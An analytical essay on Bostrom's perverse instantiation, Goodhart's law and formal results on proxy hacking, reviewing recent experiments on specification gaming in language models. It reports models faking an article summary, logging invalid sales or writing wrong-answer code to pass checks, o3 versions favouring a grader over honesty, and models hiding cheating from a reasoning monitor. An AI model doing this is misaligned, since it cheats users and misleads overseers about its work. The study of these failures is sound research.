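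This leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI has a reason to revise its final goal, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the AI has not learned anything. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The AI adjusts its beliefs, its plans and the possible versions of its goal until they fit together, and any of them can be revised.

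Petersen then argues that coherence leads towards ethics. A coherent agent's plans have to fit the goals of its future selves, and for software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. The AI can also see that it is a descendant of its designers' purposes, so what they wanted is relevant to what it should want. Their purposes are entangled with other people's, and an agent that tries to make everyone's goals cohere is doing something very like ethical reasoning. Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical in this way. He grants that the argument fails for an AI whose goal is simple enough to write out completely.

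The backward step, from the AI to its designers, is the weakest. An agent has a reason to care whether its future selves share its goals, because they will carry those goals out. Adopting its designers' goals does nothing to advance the goals it has now. A woman who knows her parents wanted her to be a doctor can become a musician without being incoherent. Petersen could answer that the AI's goal is still unsettled, so its designers' intentions are evidence about what the goal is. That is true if the designers built the AI to treat their intentions as evidence, but then their design, more than coherence, explains why it adopts their goals.

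### What language models change

In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2015) denies that ethics is an especially hard problem for AI. *Superintelligence 20* quotes his complaint that Bostrom uses the difficulty of vision to show how hard values are, while taking for granted that researchers will solve vision. Davis also argues that an AI able to manipulate people would need to understand their morality, and he sees no reason we couldn't then get it to follow that morality. He suggests choosing a group of admirable dead people, whom the AI cannot manipulate, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

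One reader worried that the AI might rewrite the biographies. Another thought a goal that referred to the people themselves instead of the books could avoid this. More basically, Davis's instruction requires the AI to understand it when it receives its goal. Bostrom doubted that this would ever happen, because an unintelligent AI may be unable to represent human values, while a superintelligent one may resist any attempt to change the values it already has.

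Language models can discuss happiness in detail, and people can still retrain them. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asks what this means for earlier arguments from MIRI. He addresses the problem of obtaining a function that gives the value of any outcome, which programmers could in principle connect to a maximiser. He insists that he is not accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs would fail to understand human values. An AI that understands values might still not provide such a function, because it could lie or stay silent. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would tell anyone who asked which outcomes were good, about as reliably as an average person. Barnett concludes that this part of the problem turned out easier than Yudkowsky expected when he stressed the complexity of human values.

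Soares replied that he had never argued that getting an AI to understand ethics was a hard part, so he only partly understood why GPT-4's answers should matter. Another reader said that a more powerful AI needs a more accurate objective, and that average human judgment would not be accurate enough for a superintelligence. Barnett doubted that survival required a nearly perfect statement of human values.

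Barnett's evidence is about the expression claim and the reply about accuracy is about the adequacy claim, so both can be right. If a model misjudges one plan in a million, someone who asks it about ten plans will almost certainly see no mistakes. But an AI that searches a billion plans for the highest rating will come across about a thousand misjudged ones, and it will choose one of them if the mistake makes that plan look better than every good plan.

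The dispute resumed in November 2025. In *Varieties of Doom*, a writer who signs as JDP claimed, against Bostrom, that AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent. As evidence he quoted Bostrom's remark that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". A reader, Habryka, objected that the quotation means the opposite of what JDP needed. After a long exchange, JDP restated his point, saying that Bostrom's superintelligence understands happiness only after its goal is fixed, whereas developers can now have a good representation of happiness before they set a goal.

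Habryka was right about the quotation, and JDP was right about the order of events in Bostrom's book. The order matters because Bensinger's argument also relied on it. Developers now usually start by training a model to predict text, which is when it learns most of its concepts, and then shape its behaviour.

Other readers replied that having a concept inside a model is different from being able to use it. Nobody can reliably extract the exact concept of human values from one network and make it the goal of another. One reader thought Bostrom would be refuted only if training a model that understood our values early also made it care about them. JDP did not claim that this happens by default, and he expected bad results from simply rewarding an AI for pleasing a language model that acts as judge. He thought the problem had gone from impossible even in principle to "merely tricky".

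### Values written in English

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe in ordinary English how the models should behave. People write these documents by hand, but the documents are very unlike the utility function Bostrom had in mind. They can use words such as "harm" and "honest" without defining them in terms of memory addresses, because the model has already learned how people use them. They also don't assign a number to every possible outcome. Anthropic's constitution relies mostly on explained values and the model's judgment, with a few absolute prohibitions, while the Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

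The expression claim has little force against documents like these. Bostrom thought that laws work because judges interpret them with common sense, and a language model can also apply a good deal of common sense to a written rule. For example, it would not interpret Asimov's laws as a call to put everyone in a coma.

The adequacy claim needs a new argument, because the model does not execute the document as a program. The companies use it in training, and the goals that training produces may differ from the text even if the text is excellent. To apply Bostrom's argument here, one would have to show that training produces an agent that strongly maximises some criterion, and that this criterion has a perverse instantiation. This could happen if developers reward a model according to a second model's score for how well it has followed the document. That score is then the criterion, and a capable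 enough model might learn to raise it by misleading the second model. Developers can correct such a fault by revising the document or the training, but only while the model is unable to stop them.

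## How does it relate to specification gaming and Goodhart's law?

People had trouble with badly chosen targets long before they built any AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. In the broader form now called Goodhart's law, a proxy (a measurable criterion that stands in for what people want) tends to stop tracking what they want once they optimise it as a target.

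In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes one way this can happen. A system that optimises a function of many variables, but whose objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad if we care about one of those variables. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* called this a concise mathematical description of perverse instantiation and wondered whether it happens in practice.

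Suppose an AI divides ten units of a resource between two uses, giving x units to one and y to the other, so that x + y = 10. People care about both uses, and the true value is ln x + ln y. The AI's proxy counts only x.

| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The proxy and the true value rise together until x reaches 5. After that the true value falls, with most of the drop at the very end. Raising x from 9.9 to 9.99 increases the proxy by less than 1% but lowers the true value more than twice as much as raising x from 5 to 9 does.

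Neglecting a variable is ruinous only if people badly need some of it. The true value collapses here because the logarithm makes y indispensable. If the true value were √x + √y, people could manage without any y, and the value would fall only from 4.47 at x = 5 to 3.16 at x = 10.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

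| Variant | How the proxy fails | Does the smile example fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score | Poorly |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds | Well |
| Causal | An intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal | Well |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with different goals, breaks the link | Partly |

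*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be somewhat disappointing, but probably better than average. If a score is the sum of true quality and an equally variable, normally distributed error, a candidate who scores 10 points above average is on average 5 points better, and one who scores 20 above is 10 points better, so more selection still helps. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful.

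Smiles usually accompany happiness, but an AI that maximises smiles creates conditions in which they don't, so the example is a case of extremal Goodhart. It is also a case of causal Goodhart, of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant call "metric manipulation", in which somebody sets the measure directly, as when a teacher changes a pupil's grades without teaching anything. Paralysing a face into a smile is metric manipulation, and so is wireheading, which sets the reward signal directly.

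The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law includes the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India. The British supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Bostrom's AI exploits its instructions in much the same way, but the breeders wanted dead cobras only for the money, whereas the AI's final goal is smiles.

### When does a bad proxy lead to disaster?

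Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave an early mathematical answer. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but a robot's proxy counts only some of them. People always want more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, a robot that optimises a fixed proxy indefinitely will eventually push people's welfare below any given level, however low. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either physically impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must be able to fall low enough to do serious harm. This happens in the example with logarithms but not in the one with square roots.

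They also found two solutions. The robot could leave unchanged every attribute the proxy leaves out, which resembles Bostrom's domesticity and is just as hard to specify. Or people could keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective. A superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage might not let people change its objective.

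Later theory calls a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues on when this is possible. If an agent has a large enough continuous range of behaviours to choose from, every non-trivial proxy is hackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward. If the set of behaviours is finite, then under a mild condition there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. But a hackable proxy need not lead to disaster, because the loss may be small or the agent may never find the behaviour that causes it.

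*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves that, under five assumptions, an optimised agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not cover. The resulting harm could, here too, be fairly mild.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closest to Bostrom's conclusion. They study agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes, and they count a result as catastrophic when it is clearly worse than what an agent would achieve by acting in complete ignorance. The danger comes from competence, since a robot with an untrained neural network just falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

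Marklund and colleagues' main theorem is that a safe objective must contain at least k/p bits of information about people's preferences. Here k grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and p is the best chance a capable agent has, averaged over the environments it might face, of bringing about any one particular outcome. The minimum rises as p falls because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective has to identify many alternatives. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

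The size of this requirement depends on k and p. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and maximising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001, k is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Language models learn from far more text than that, although only some of it is about what people value. The requirement reaches billions of terabytes only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare.

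The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People do generalise between different kinds of harm, and an AI that learned from them might as well, so the conclusion is less certain than the proof alone would suggest.

Marklund and colleagues say that most known cases of this kind are benign and that designers can usually patch a flaw once they find it, but they doubt that anyone could list all the flaws in advance. They also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than an ignorant one even if its objective contains little information.

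### Strange solutions from blind search

Specification gaming means scoring well by the stated criterion in a way that its designers or users did not intend. Perverse instantiation is a special case in which the criterion is part of the agent's own final goal.

Bostrom gives some real examples in Box 9 (page 154) of surprising solutions that evolutionary algorithms found. Such an algorithm tries out many designs, keeps the ones that score best, varies them and repeats the process, without planning or understanding the task.

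Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an experiment in which researchers wanted a circuit that would generate an oscillating signal. Evolution produced a radio instead. The circuit picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them, which was enough to pass the test.

Another evolved circuit could tell two frequencies apart without a clock, a component that engineers would have thought essential. It used 37 logic cells. Five were not connected to the rest, but the circuit stopped working without them. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* suggests that these five influenced the others through magnetic fields.

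In Bostrom's biological example, researchers bred flour beetles from the groups with the smallest populations. The beetles became more cannibalistic, though the selection might instead have produced beetles that had fewer young.

Wolf-Brenner argues in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* that Bostrom's definition relies on a vague idea of intention, which makes it easy to confuse unintended solutions with unanticipated ones. For example, in 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that it estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times. Its designers hadn't anticipated that move, but it helped the program win, as they intended.

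The clockless circuit seems to belong with AlphaGo's move, since it did what the engineers wanted. The radio is a better example of specification gaming, because it would presumably stop oscillating in a room without computers, and the test never checked for that.

### Language models that game their tasks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained to score well on a reward model, an imperfect proxy for human preferences. It argued that adversarial effects were unlikely because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but it warned that later models might be able to.

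*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested more capable models in eight settings. In one, a model had to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them was empty. A simple program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and made up a summary of the missing article. In other settings, a model could reach a sales quota by recording an invalid sale, or pass a faulty programming test by writing code to produce the wrong answer.

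Every model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Rates of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to game, because some of the models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before this training.

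More reasoning effort tended to increase gaming, but the effect was weak. All six models tested at both low and high effort gamed more overall at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting.

The researchers then told the models not to use the exploit available in each setting. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It almost disappeared in the sales task but remained more common in coding. In real use, developers could not write such specific warnings because they would not know every exploit.

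This looks like what happens when Bostrom's programmers forbid the AI to interfere with facial muscles. But Bostrom's AI obeys the new condition to the letter and finds a way around it, while the language models sometimes did exactly what the instruction prohibited. Since the experiment measured only the prohibited exploit, it doesn't show how often a model would look for a similar one that wasn't prohibited. The developers have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

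*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses small grid-based games with two scores, an observed reward and a hidden one that represents what the designers want. In a game where the supervisor is sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 28.09 but a hidden reward of only 13.39, because it took a hazardous shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

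The boat race example is less convincing. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single tile that gave a reward, instead of going round the track. But its observed reward was only 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.07 by completing laps, so GPT-5-mini was stuck in a poor strategy and not gaming the score very successfully.

The prompts did not explain the aim of the games, so Çağatan and Zhao tried telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on observed reward, the gap between observed and hidden reward widened.

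A good hidden score could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well in a game that tests whether an AI resists interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

### What do these systems want?

None of this shows what the systems pursue as an end in itself. A model might invent a summary because it is aiming for a high score, or because training has made it tend to fill in missing information.

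OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, have tried to separate these possibilities. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then uses the style its graders supposedly prefer more than the other copy does, the model is following the graders' supposed preference over the leadership's.

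They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more strongly. In a test where a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise, a late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Another late version, asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones and answered 4.

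This is some of the best evidence for Bostrom's reply to the objection from understanding, because the model knew what the user wanted and did something else. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker might value the grader's approval for its own sake or only as a means to something else, and their method can't distinguish the two.

Penalising such behaviour can create another proxy. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The reasoning stopped revealing the intention, but the model often went on cheating, so the training had made the reasoning a less useful sign of what the model was doing. This resembles the concealment in Bostrom's treacherous turn, although the penalty could have favoured silence about cheating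 without the model planning to hide anything.

A trained system may also acquire a goal that nobody specified, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The programmers had rewarded the correct thing, so closing loopholes in the criterion would not have helped.

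Goal misgeneralisation makes it doubtful that a trained AI would adopt the stated criterion as its final goal, the way the AI does in Bostrom's examples.

### How much of Bostrom's argument have the experiments tested?

The experiments strongly support the claim that people overlook ways of satisfying a criterion, since even simple tests written by experts had loopholes. They also show that a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. The evidence is more mixed on whether greater capability makes the problem worse. Reinforcement learning increased gaming substantially, but extra reasoning had only a small effect, and the large differences between Grok 4 and the Claude models suggest that developers' choices matter too.

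The harm was also limited and recoverable. A user can delete an invented summary, and a developer can correct a faulty test and retrain the model. In nearly every case the system gamed a task or a grader, and nobody knew whether the criterion was its final goal. No experiment has tested a system with a decisive strategic advantage, or shown that an AI would pursue a flawed criterion to the extremes in Bostrom's examples when people could no longer stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that research on specification errors can show that a particular failure occurs but cannot by itself establish a probability of extinction.
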